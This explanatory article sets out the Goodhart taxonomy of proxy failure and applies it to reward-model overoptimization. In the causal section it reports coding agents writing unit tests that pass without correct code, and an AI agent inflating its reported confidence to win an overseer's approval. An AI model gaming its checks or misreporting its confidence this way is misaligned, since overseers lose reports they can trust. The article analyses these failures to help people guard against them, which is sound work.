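# The Goodhart taxonomy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial proxy failure

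## What the four types are and how to tell them apart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal often stops tracking it once people try to raise the measure. For example, a ministry might notice that exam scores rise with learning, pay schools by their scores, and find years later that scores have risen but learning has not. The Goodhart taxonomy divides such failures by mechanism into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction is useful because the types need different remedies. For instance, keeping a measure secret may stop people from gaming it but does not reduce its random error.

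Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, statistical estimates of how much money people would want to hold failed across the developed world, and almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

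### Goal, proxy and pressure

Neither wording includes a mechanism, and describing one requires some notation. Let V be the goal, which is what the person optimizing wants. Let U be the proxy, the measure they optimize instead because it was correlated with V in the past. For a basketball scout who wants able players and picks tall ones, V is ability and U is height.

Optimization pressure is how strongly someone seeks high values of U. Scott Garrabrant, who devised the taxonomy, has described n bits of optimization as drawing 2ⁿ cases at random and keeping the one with the highest U. Ten bits gives the best of 1,024 cases, and twenty bits gives the best of about a million. Garrabrant doubted that most optimization looks like this, and so does David Manheim in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, moves step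 by step in whatever direction improves the score. It can reach a very high value after visiting few points, so the number of points visited is a poor guide to the pressure. Manheim suggests looking at how extreme the resulting proxy values are compared with those in the rest of the space. The random-draw model is a simplification, but it is still the easiest one to reason with.

A person can get high values of U by selection or by intervention. In selection, they choose among existing cases by proxy value and leave the cases unchanged. In intervention, they act on the world to change the proxy or something connected to it. A scout who picks the tallest applicant is selecting, while a coach who tries to make players taller is intervening. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* gives the filter, which accepts some elements and rejects others, as the most basic example of selection. It contrasts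 selection with control, as when a heat-seeking missile steers by feedback from its sensors. This is related to the distinction between selection and intervention but differs from it, because control concerns how an optimizer works, while intervention is any act that changes the cases.

### From three mechanisms to four

Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. Garrabrant's *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an early version of the taxonomy, had only three types and did not include the causal one. The word "curse" came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who used it to describe how even a neutral search for high U tends to find places where U exceeds V.

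On 30 December 2017 Garrabrant replaced this version with a post called "Goodhart Taxonomy". It added the causal type and proposed that there are "(at least) four different mechanisms" by which proxies fail under optimization. As "at least" indicates, Garrabrant never claimed that the list was complete.

Manheim, who had been writing about the law since 2016, then helped Garrabrant turn the post into a ten-page paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which they posted in March 2018 and last revised in February 2019. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) added a formal setting and divided the types into subtypes. In their setting, the regulator, their name for whoever chooses the proxy and optimizes by it, admits only states of the world where the proxy exceeds some threshold c. They call the goal G and the proxy M, for metric, where Garrabrant's post has V and U. Raising c raises the optimization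 pressure. Taking the best of a thousand candidates is much like admitting only the top tenth of a percent.

### The four types in basketball

The correlation between height and basketball ability can illustrate all four types, and much of the example came from readers. In the comments under Garrabrant's post, a reader with the username Unnamed pointed out the correlation and described how using height to judge ability could lead to regressional, extremal and adversarial failure. Garrabrant added a version of the example to the post. It also appears beside the definitions in *New paper*, MIRI's March 2018 announcement, where Garrabrant introduced his work with Manheim.

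Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. A random seven-footer (2.13 m) in his twenties would probably play basketball well, because height helps, but probably not well enough for the NBA. The league's most valuable player at the time of the post was 6'3" (1.91 m). A scout who picks the tallest person available gets exceptional height but ordinary levels of the other things a player needs, such as coordination and years of practice. The relation between height and ability hasn't changed, but it was always imperfect, and the imperfection becomes apparent when the scout picks from the top of the list.

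In extremal Goodhart, the observed relation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds at extreme proxy values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8'11" (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and died at 22. A line drawn through the heights and abilities of ordinary people would place him far above every professional, but he would have struggled to play at all. A height of nearly nine feet has a different cause from a height of seven feet, so there was little reason to expect the line to continue. The scout's data would not have revealed the problem, because people like Wadlow are so rare that they barely affect the overall correlation between height and ability.

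Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention raises the proxy, or alters what links it to the goal, without advancing the goal. Garrabrant's example swaps the roles, so that the goal is to be tall and the proxy is skill at basketball. Someone who notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow will become a better player but no taller, because height contributes to skill and not the other way round. Another reader proposed a case that keeps the scout's goal and proxy, in which a college team of the early 1900s puts its players in high-heeled shoes. The players are taller, but also slower and more often injured. Garrabrant conceded that people mostly avoid causal mistakes as obvious as these. The dangerous ones are presumably those where nobody is sure which way the causation runs.

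In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with a different goal exploits or responds to the use of the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height because they know that scouts like it, and they would have no reason to lie if scouts didn't care about height. In Unnamed's version, a college player grows his hair upward so that teams will measure to the top of it. In Garrabrant's model, this agent has a goal W, here a large contract, which competes with V for the same resources, since a contract that goes to the player with tall hair cannot go to a better player. The agent therefore has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, and the more it does so, the less they coincide with high values of V.

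### Questions for a diagnosis

These definitions give three questions to ask when a measure has failed. They are best asked in order, because a causal or adversarial failure can easily produce the pattern that the last question is about.

1. Does the failure disappear if the regulator only chooses among existing cases and changes none of them? Then it is causal.
2. Does another agent know about the measure and gain from a high reading? Then it is probably adversarial.
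3. Does more pressure bring smaller and smaller gains in the goal, or does it push the goal down? Shrinking gains usually mean regressional failure, and a decline usually means extremal failure.

Garrabrant uses the first question to distinguish causal failure from the other three types. The best basketball players in a crowd will be tall, so skill is a good criterion for finding tall people, but training people at basketball won't make them taller. The regulator can compare cases that reached a high proxy value on their own with cases that somebody pushed there. If the goal is high in the first group but not in the second, the intervention caused the failure.

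Optimizing a measure only lightly does not prevent causal failure. Manheim imagines someone filling a cup who judges progress by how close the water is to the rim. Overfilling the cup, so that water spills everywhere, is an extremal failure. Moving the cup up against a wall to catch more water, and breaking it on the wall, is a causal failure that takes hardly any optimization.

The question covers only changes that the regulator makes. A player who grows his hair also changes his measured height, but the scout has only selected players, so the resulting error falls under the second question. The other agent needs aims of its own and some influence over the reading, but it need not be hostile. Most employees whose pay depends on a number fit this description. Motive alone proves little, so it helps to check whether the readings shifted after people learned what they were for, and whether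 the gap between the reading and an independent check is widest among those with the most to gain. If draft hopefuls turned out to be two inches shorter than they had stated, while people with no interest in the draft had stated their heights correctly, the scout would have strong evidence that the hopefuls had inflated theirs.

The third question is harder to answer because it requires measuring the goal separately from the proxy, probably with more effort, at several levels of pressure. The scout could hold a trial for the tallest person out of ten, then out of a thousand, then out of a million, repeating each draw often enough to average out luck. If the failure is regressional, each larger pool still yields a better player on average, though by less each time. The player is worse than their height suggested, but a scout with no other information should still take the tallest. If the failure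 is extremal, ability rises for a while and then falls as the pool grows, so the scout would have done better with a smaller pool. A proxy value well outside the range in which anyone observed the original relation is an early hint of extremal failure. In Manheim's view, a long search is not a warning sign by itself, because it may only mean that the search was inefficient.

The shape of the curve in the last question points to the wrong type in one case, which the next section explains. Manheim and Garrabrant also warn that the types often occur together. Regressional failure is present whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same thing, so it will remain after the regulator has dealt with everything else. Adversarial failure can also exploit extremal failure. As Garrabrant noted in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an adversary only has to spoil the relation between U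 and V at the highest values of U, because the regulator will pick those cases. A "yes" to one question is therefore a reason to fix that problem and then ask all three again.

### Fit with the original law

Garrabrant regards the adversarial type as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and in the three-level version allowed that the extremal type also contributes. The monetary case supports this only loosely. In 1970 the Bank of England found a stable relation between the stock of money, incomes and interest rates. In 1971 it lifted its controls on bank credit, partly because of that finding. Banks then competed hard for deposits by offering better rates, and within a couple of years the relation for the broad definition of money had broken down. The banks were responding to a change in the rules, but they wanted market share and had no particular interest in the Bank's statistics.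 "Adversarial" fits them well only if it covers any agent with a different goal who reacts to a policy, including one who isn't gaming a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that their categories do not match what was originally discussed as Goodhart's law.

The regressional type is the furthest from Goodhart's original law. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that it is not an instance of the law. Suppose taller players are better on average all the way up the scale, and none of the other three failures is present. Height was then a decent but imperfect measure before the scout began to use it, and it is no worse afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. The essay would reserve the name "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error that comes with any imperfect correlation, although it grants that this error may be larger at the extremes than people expect.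 Manheim replied that the paper had already admitted or addressed much of this, and that he and Garrabrant had found the adversarial type the least clear.

The objection seems right about what Goodhart meant, but it is a weaker reason to drop the category from a diagnosis. A regulator whose chosen cases keep falling short of their scores will want to know whether the measure has broken, and sometimes it has not. Without a name for that situation, the regulator may well discard the best measure available.

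## Failures from choosing the highest score: regressional and extremal

Regressional and extremal failure can both happen when someone measures a set of cases and picks the one with the highest score. Neither requires an intervention or an adversary.

### Regressional failure

The usual model is U = V + X, where U is the score and the noise X is independent of the goal V. Suppose that V and X both follow a standard normal distribution and that the highest-scoring case has U = 4. Because V and X have the same distribution and add up to 4, each has an expected value of 2. Anyone who treats the score as an estimate of the goal will therefore overestimate the goal by 2 on average.

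If the goal and the noise have different spreads, they share the score in proportion to their variances. For normal variables with mean 0, the expected goal at a score of u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected goal value. In the example, a case with U = 4 is worth 2 on average and a case with U = 3 is worth 1.5, so the case with the top score is the best choice even though its score is higher than its expected goal value. Choosing from more cases brings diminishing gains because very high scores are rare. The best-scoring of ten cases has an expected goal value of about 1.1, the best of a thousand 2.3, and the best of a million 3.4. Selecting directly on V would give 3.2 from a thousand cases.

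The winner's curse is an example of regressional failure. The bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win the auction, and so tends to overpay. Manheim and Garrabrant equate regressional failure with "tails come apart", the idea that even when two quantities correlate strongly, the cases with the most of one are seldom the cases with the most of the other.

The numbers also bear on the objection that regressional failure isn't an instance of Goodhart's law because the measure gets no worse. Whether it gets worse depends on what it is used for. It predicts V as well as ever, since each extra point of U predicts an extra half point of V at every level. But the correlation between U and V falls from 0.71 among all cases to about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores, where cases have nearly the same score and still differ a good deal in V. The essay that raised the objection mentioned this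 effect but dismissed it as something that happens whenever one looks at a narrow range. That seems fair as far as prediction goes, but for a person choosing between two finalists, the measure is less informative than the overall correlation suggests.

Three remedies follow from the model. The most direct is to use a less noisy proxy. Halving the standard deviation of the noise raises the expected goal value of the highest-scoring case in a thousand from 2.3 to 2.9.

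Shrinking each score by multiplying it by the fraction in the formula also helps. This corrects the forecast, but it can change the winner only when some scores are noisier than others. With Var(V) = 1, a score of 4 with a noise variance of 3 shrinks to 1, while a score of 3 with a noise variance of 0.5 shrinks only to 2.

Someone who doesn't know the variances can still get an unbiased estimate by using a second proxy with independent error. They select cases by the first proxy and then measure them with the second, which will average 2 for cases that scored 4 on the first. Machine-learning researchers do this when they test a model on data they did not use in training. The second score also becomes biased once anyone selects by it, for example by trying many models on the same test data and reporting the best result.

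### Extremal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two subtypes. In one, model insufficiency, the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the regulator has only approximated it from a limited range of observations. Suppose V = U − U²/20 and all observations have U between 0 and 1. The squared term never exceeds 0.05 in that range, so a straight line fits almost perfectly. But the goal peaks at 5 when U = 10 and falls back to 0 at U = 20, where the line predicts about 19.

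In a change in regime, the relation itself is different at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so a given reading then corresponds to more damage than before. The change can also be in the world, even when the instrument works perfectly. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Studying the ordinary range more carefully can fix model insufficiency, but it won't reveal a change in regime.

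Garrabrant's mathematical example of extremal failure starts from two correlated normal variables and removes every point outside a circle, as if such points were physically impossible. Take standard normal U and V with a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 5. The boundary removes only about one point in five thousand, so it would hardly show in the data. Its effect at high scores is nevertheless large:

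| U | Expected V without the boundary | Expected V with the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 2.59 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 1.98 |
| 4.9 | 3.92 | 0.88 |

The expected goal peaks at about 2.7, near U = 3.7, and then falls, because a very high U limits how large V can be. At U = 4.5 the largest possible V is 2.18, and at U = 5 it is zero. Random sampling would need more than a hundred million points to find one with U above 4.5, though gradient descent could get there in a few steps.

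The worst case can also be the one with the highest score. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to give answers that score well on a learned reward. In Gans's formula, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. A smaller λ means more pressure. As an illustration, suppose that a model has only three possible answers:

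| Answer | Original probability | Proxy U | Goal V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | 1% | 2 | −1 |

The proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.83, but the harmful answer has the highest score. With r = U, the formula gives an expected goal of 0.48 before training and 0.66 at λ = 1. The expected goal then peaks and returns to 0.66 at λ = 0.5, before dropping to −0.05 at λ = 0.25 and almost to −1 at λ = 0.1. Gans also gives an example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable answers, although the reward looked predictive beforehand.

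The penalty λ is a form of regularization, which adds terms that hold an optimizer back from extreme or complicated solutions. An alternative is quantilization, in which the regulator picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary cases instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the example, a random pick from the top half is harmful 2% of the time and has an expected goal of 0.96. A pick from the top tenth is harmful 10% of the time and has an expected goal of 0.8. In general, picking from the top fraction q makes any case at most 1/q times as likely as it was among ordinary cases, so a disaster that was rare enough at first stays rare.

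Both remedies reduce the expected goal value when the relation between proxy and goal holds even at the highest scores. In the regressional model with equal variances, a random pick from the top 10% has an expected goal value of 1.2, about half that of the highest scorer of a thousand. The right amount of caution depends on where the relation breaks down, and data from the ordinary range may not show where that is.

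### Measuring both effects in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on a goal changes as a model is optimized harder against a proxy. Their proxies were reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring human preference at every level of optimization would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave its answers.

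They applied pressure by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. For both they measured the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers lies from the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of a thousand. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

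- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α controls the early rise and β the later decline. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores began to fall later.

The proxy score rose roughly in a straight line with d, and Gao and colleagues interpreted the gap between its slope and α as regressional failure. They thought β mostly reflected extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not attribute the gold score's decline to regressional failure because, under the shrinkage formula, the gold score can only rise with the proxy score. But the formula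 assumes normal noise, or noise within narrow bounds, and they acknowledged that some other kind of noise might also explain the decline. The experiment did not test this interpretation of α and β.

If this interpretation is right, retraining the reward model on fresh answers from the new region would repair extremal failure but not regressional failure. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining at k points during optimization. Assuming that the coefficients stay the same each time, the gold score gains βd log k, while the shortfall in α remains. A KL penalty slowed the model's divergence but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

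The 2022 curves left open how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. They modelled answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and proved that, up to constants, the largest attainable gain grows as

√min(K, log C),

where K is the allowed KL divergence and C is the number of comparisons in the data. Once K exceeds log C, further pressure cannot help. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify choosing among at most about ten times as many answers. Data also pays off very slowly. Leaving constants aside, doubling the gain that a thousand comparisons can support would take a trillion.

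They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, varying the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the square root of log C explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, plain log C 99.0%, √C 80.3% and C itself 57.1%. The experiment clearly rules out fast growth but barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms, and with noisy labels plain log C fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The gold score again came from a model, not from people, and they did not train the answering model by reinforcement learning. Still, the result gives developers a rule for setting the KL budget before they optimize, whereas the 2022 curves had to be fitted first. The theory behind it is also close to the regressional model, which suggests that imperfect information alone may determine the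 height of the peak, whatever causes the decline after it.

### When the noise has a heavy tail

Normal noise almost never produces a huge error. Heavy-tailed noise, such as power-law noise, occasionally does, and a search for the highest score will find it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) keeps the model U = V + X, with noise independent of the goal, and examines the results under different distributions.

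With a goal between 0 and 1 and exponential noise, the expected goal rises at first and then stays level however high the score. With power-law noise, it rises and then falls back to the average of a random pick. At a very high threshold, only cases with enormous noise get through, and a difference of 1 in the goal hardly affects their chances. A high overall correlation between score and goal gives little protection. In unfavourable cases, trouble can start at the top 14% for a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal has a heavier tail than the noise, however, an extreme score usually reflects an extreme goal.

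El-Mhamdi and Hoang called the law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and redefined the terms by what happens to the expected goal as the score rises without limit:

| Outcome | Expected goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Goes to its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed noise |
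| Benign | Goes to its maximum, although the correlation among top scores vanishes | Normal goal and normal noise |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed noise |
| Strong | Goes to its minimum | Exponential goal, heavy-tailed noise that is largest when the goal is low |

In the strong example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, which is the opposite of what happens with independent noise. The thickness of the tail is therefore not the only factor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the noise averages zero at every level of the goal. Like the strong example, this case requires noise that depends on the goal.

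These results qualify Garrabrant's verdict that regressional failure is by far the most benign type and that one should still take the top score. The advice is sound for normal noise, which the 2018 paper assumed. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that it also holds when normal noise is correlated with the goal, provided that the goal varies more than the noise. But it does not follow from U = V + X alone, because with heavy-tailed noise, a failure that exactly fits the regressional definition can cancel the whole benefit of selection. Even then, if the noise is independent of V, a higher V never lowers a case's chance of clearing the threshold, so the selected cases are never worse on average than a random one, whereas under extremal failure they can be.

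The shape of the curve can also make this case look like extremal failure, because the goal rises and then falls, but the cause is noise. Measuring the winners again can distinguish the two if the noise is independent each time. A score that came from a freak error will drop on the second measurement, whereas a truly extreme value, such as Robert Wadlow's height, will stay about the same.

Heavy tails also make the KL penalty a weaker remedy. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward. Suppose that one in a trillion of the original model's answers has a proxy score above a million. A new model that gives such an answer once in a thousand times has an average score of around a thousand or more. Because its other answers are the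 same as before, its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02, and the true reward barely improves. If the scores were normally distributed, an answer that extreme would be so improbable that the penalty would rule it out.

Little is known about how often real measures have heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops are one source. In their toy simulation, a recommender adapted to a user whose stated taste drifted towards whatever it had already shown, and the measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another setting would have scored 56,539 on the goal.

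Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for general-purpose AI nobody can know the tail in advance, because nobody can write down the goal. They consider the strong outcome a plausible default and call for limiting optimization by stopping early or restricting model size. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for a safety margin but weak evidence that the tail is heavy, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example needed dependence as well as a heavy tail. Where people can check the goal on a sample, they can look for the peak by experiment, as Aouad and colleagues did with their gold model. The case for a fixed limit is therefore strongest for goals that nobody can check, although the theorems do not show where to set it.

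## Failures from intervening and from other agents: causal and adversarial

Causal failure needs the regulator to change something, and adversarial failure needs another agent who responds to the proxy.

### Causal failure

Suppose a hidden cause X contributes to both the proxy U and the goal V, so that U = X + error and V = X + error. X and the two errors are independent standard normal variables. If a regulator finds a case with U = 2, its expected V is 1, because a high U is evidence of a high X. If the regulator instead takes a case at random and forces its U to 2, the expected V stays at 0, because forcing U doesn't change X.

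The regulator can't discover this from the correlation between U and V, which is 0.5. If U caused V, the correlation could be the same, and forcing U to 2 would raise the expected V to 1.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator might intervene. One is a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. In the example, setting X to 2 in every case raises the average of both U and V to 2, so the intervention works. But differences in X were the only reason U and V varied together, so their correlation is now zero. If the regulator then selects the cases with the highest U, V will not improve further. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on both tests may rise, but the first test will probably predict the second less well.

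The regulator can also intervene on an intermediary, a variable through which the goal affects the proxy. Garrabrant had earlier tentatively suggested the example of a person who avoids doctors because people who hear no bad news about their health tend to be healthy. Poor health leads to a diagnosis, which leads to bad news. Skipping the appointment prevents the bad news but does not improve the person's health.

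The third intervention changes the metric directly, as when a teacher alters students' grades. If the teacher alters only some of them, the grades as a whole still measure learning, but less accurately.

A regulator can cause this kind of failure even with a correct model. Manheim and Garrabrant describe someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be accurate, but the builder fails to foresee that enough windmills in one area will slow the wind there, after which the model will no longer apply.

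A wrong causal model does not lead to causal failure if the regulator uses it only for selection. Someone who wrongly believes that U causes V will still find that cases with U = 2 have an average V of 1, because selection depends on how the proxy and the goal vary together, whatever the reason. A wrong model can still hide a source of error. An unnoticed intermediary may add noise, which makes regressional failure worse. Or the regulator may start selecting within a group where every case has the same X, so that U no longer predicts V at all. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this second error to extremal failure, since the relation seen in the original data doesn't hold in the new group. Both errors need the same remedies as regressional and extremal failure, and more caution about interventions would not help.

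### Can a careful regulator avoid causal errors?

In 2017 Garrabrant suggested two ways to avoid causal failure. One is to choose among existing cases wherever possible. For instance, picking the algorithm that does best on some test inputs doesn't change how well that algorithm performs, so causal failure can't occur. The other is to infer the causal structure with statistical methods and check that the proxy causes the goal before changing the proxy. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal failure. He thought most AI systems did not act in settings where causal errors would matter and that the others could easily avoid them.

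Manheim disagreed in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), arguing that causal structure is hard to infer even from randomized trials. If several changes interact, a full answer requires testing every combination, and ten yes-or-no changes have 1,024 combinations. Manheim also called the problem NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves every large case quickly. When a reader asked in what sense this was true, he pointed to a paper and said that computational complexity was not his field. Inferring causal structure is hard in practice whether or not the problem is NP-hard. In one of his examples, a regulator gets rid of birds because they eat crops, and overlooks the other pests that the birds eat.

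Manheim also doubted that limiting an AI system's impact would solve the problem. A system limited this way prefers plans that it predicts will change little else in the world. But it predicts with the same causal model that led to the bad plan, so its impact estimate will also omit any effect missing from the model. People who judge a plan by its projected results have the same difficulty.

A reader proposed that the system should explain how its plan will affect the proxy. If a plan would raise scores on a happiness questionnaire by hacking it, a person could reject the plan without understanding the hack. Manheim replied that people would need to understand the domain, and often they don't. He allowed that a system might stay safe by recognizing where it doesn't understand the causes and taking extra care there. His argument therefore holds against impact limits that rely on a single causal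 model, but it is weaker against a system that tracks its own uncertainty.

Manheim expected causal errors to appear after deployment, not in limited tests, because test settings are usually very well specified and causes become hard to infer only in complex systems that people don't fully understand. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, now provide a better example than Garrabrant had. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) point out that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, are a symptom of good code and not a cause of it. Careful developers tend to write both good code and tests, but a language model asked to add tests can write ones that pass without doing any of the work that usually makes code correct. This is the example with the shared cause X, where X is care and the model has forced U. Belenky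 and colleagues offer it as an illustration and do not measure how often it happens.

Gao and colleagues also give a causal version of their answer-length example. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Training against a reward model that has learned to reward length may then produce longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like regressional failure in their experiments, so their curves can't show how much of it occurred. The optimization method should matter, though. Choosing the longest of several ordinary answers is selection, and it should still favour informative ones. Reinforcement learning may instead teach the model to pad its answers, which is an intervention. If length predicts quality among ordinary answers but not among the trained model's answers, padding is a likely explanation.

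The most direct way to check a proxy is to run an experiment that changes it in the way the regulator intends to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general rule that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. Online companies can do this with controlled experiments, in which they show a change to a random group of users. The average result can mislead, because a change that raises both clicks and satisfaction among most users might lower satisfaction among others while still raising their clicks. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for scoring the reliability of proxies in such experiments, therefore looks for segments of users in which the proxy gives the wrong signal. If a proxy has a high overall correlation but fails in particular segments, those failures may be an early warning.

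### A causal effect with an agent in it

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, derive the size of one Goodhart effect in closed form. An AI agent wants permission for an action that has a probability p of succeeding. It knows p and reports a confidence r, and an overseer approves the action with probability q(r). The agent loses β(r − p)² for inaccuracy and gains γ from approval. For a smooth approval rule and a small γ, its best report is approximately

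r = p + (γ / 2β) × q′(p),

where q′(p) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the report. The steeper the rule and the more the agent values approval relative to accuracy, the more it exaggerates.

In the running example, γ/β = 0.09 and the overseer wants to approve only actions with at least a 40% chance of success. If the chance of approval equals the reported chance of success, agents exaggerate by 0.045, which the overseer can easily subtract. But this rule often approves bad actions and rejects good ones. If the overseer instead approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent whose action has only a 10% chance of success can report 0.4, because approval is worth exaggerating by up to 0.3. Requiring a report of 0.7 solves this. Agents with a chance of 40% or more will exaggerate as far as they need to, and the rest won't, because they would have to exaggerate by more than 0.3.

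The overseer can therefore make the right decisions from inflated reports if it knows γ/β, which depends on how the agent was trained. This helps only if nobody else relies on the reports, because a clinician who reads the same number as a probability will get the probability wrong.

Lovén and Tarkoma call their formula a quantitative instance of causal Goodhart. It fits the adversarial type at least as well, because the shift comes from an agent that seeks approval whether or not the overseer would want to give it. Manheim and Garrabrant's subtypes allow for this overlap because they include cases where an agent makes the causal intervention.

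### Misalignment and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failure by the source of the agent's motive. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a different goal and exploits the selection it knows the regulator will make later. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of electricity markets that set prices with a known optimization procedure. The owner of power plants or power lines can schedule maintenance to move prices in its favour, as Manheim reports Enron did.

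A reader commenting on *New Paper Expanding on the Goodhart Taxonomy* proposed another case. A funder wants practical applications and prioritizes grant proposals that promise them. Researchers who care only about theory write about applications in their proposals and then work on theory.

In a cobra effect, the regulator's incentive adds the regulator's proxy to the agent's existing goal. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it, supposedly leaving more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the situation "supposed", so the story is best taken as an illustration.

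The story is an example of what they call a normal cobra effect, in which the agent changes the causal structure. The authorities expected the number of dead cobras to depend on how many people hunted them. They had not considered that people could also breed cobras, and the reward gave people a reason to do so. The same act can be causal or adversarial, depending on whether a regulator or an agent performs it. A teacher who raises grades to meet their own target is a regulator manipulating a metric. If a ministry pays the teacher according to those grades, the teacher is an agent and the result is a cobra effect.

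In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent responds to the incentive by selection alone, which creates extremal failure or worsens regressional failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give no example, but surgeons paid by their patients' survival rate would fit if they operated only on the healthiest patients. The survival rate reflects both the surgeons' skill and the patients' health, and the surgeons would be selecting for health without improving anyone's chances. Auditors who look only for falsified or manufactured results would miss this.

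### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently, according to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018). Manheim and Garrabrant call their model of adversarial misalignment "Campbell's law".

In the model, the regulator's proxy is U = V + X, where X is error. The agent has a goal W. Once it knows which proxy the regulator will use, it selects cases by its own metric, W × X. Suppose V, X and W are independent standard normal variables. On its own, the agent's metric seems useless because it has zero correlation with W. W × X is high when W and X are both far above zero, but also when both are far below zero.

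The regulator then keeps only the cases where U is at least 2, about 8% of the total. Selecting for the proxy also selects for the error, so the mean of X rises from 0 to about 1.3. Most cases with a very low X fail the regulator's test. Among the cases that pass, W and W × X have a correlation of about 0.87.

The agent can exploit this by acting first. Suppose it removes every case in which W × X is below 1. This filter alone leaves the average W at 0, but after the regulator's selection the average W is about 1.25, compared with 0 without the filter. The regulator gets less of what it wanted, because the average V of the chosen cases falls from about 1.3 to 1.0. In the grant example, V might be the practical value of a project, X the exaggeration in the proposal, and W the project's theoretical interest. Researchers use the agent's metric when they submit their most exaggerated proposals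 for their favourite theoretical projects.

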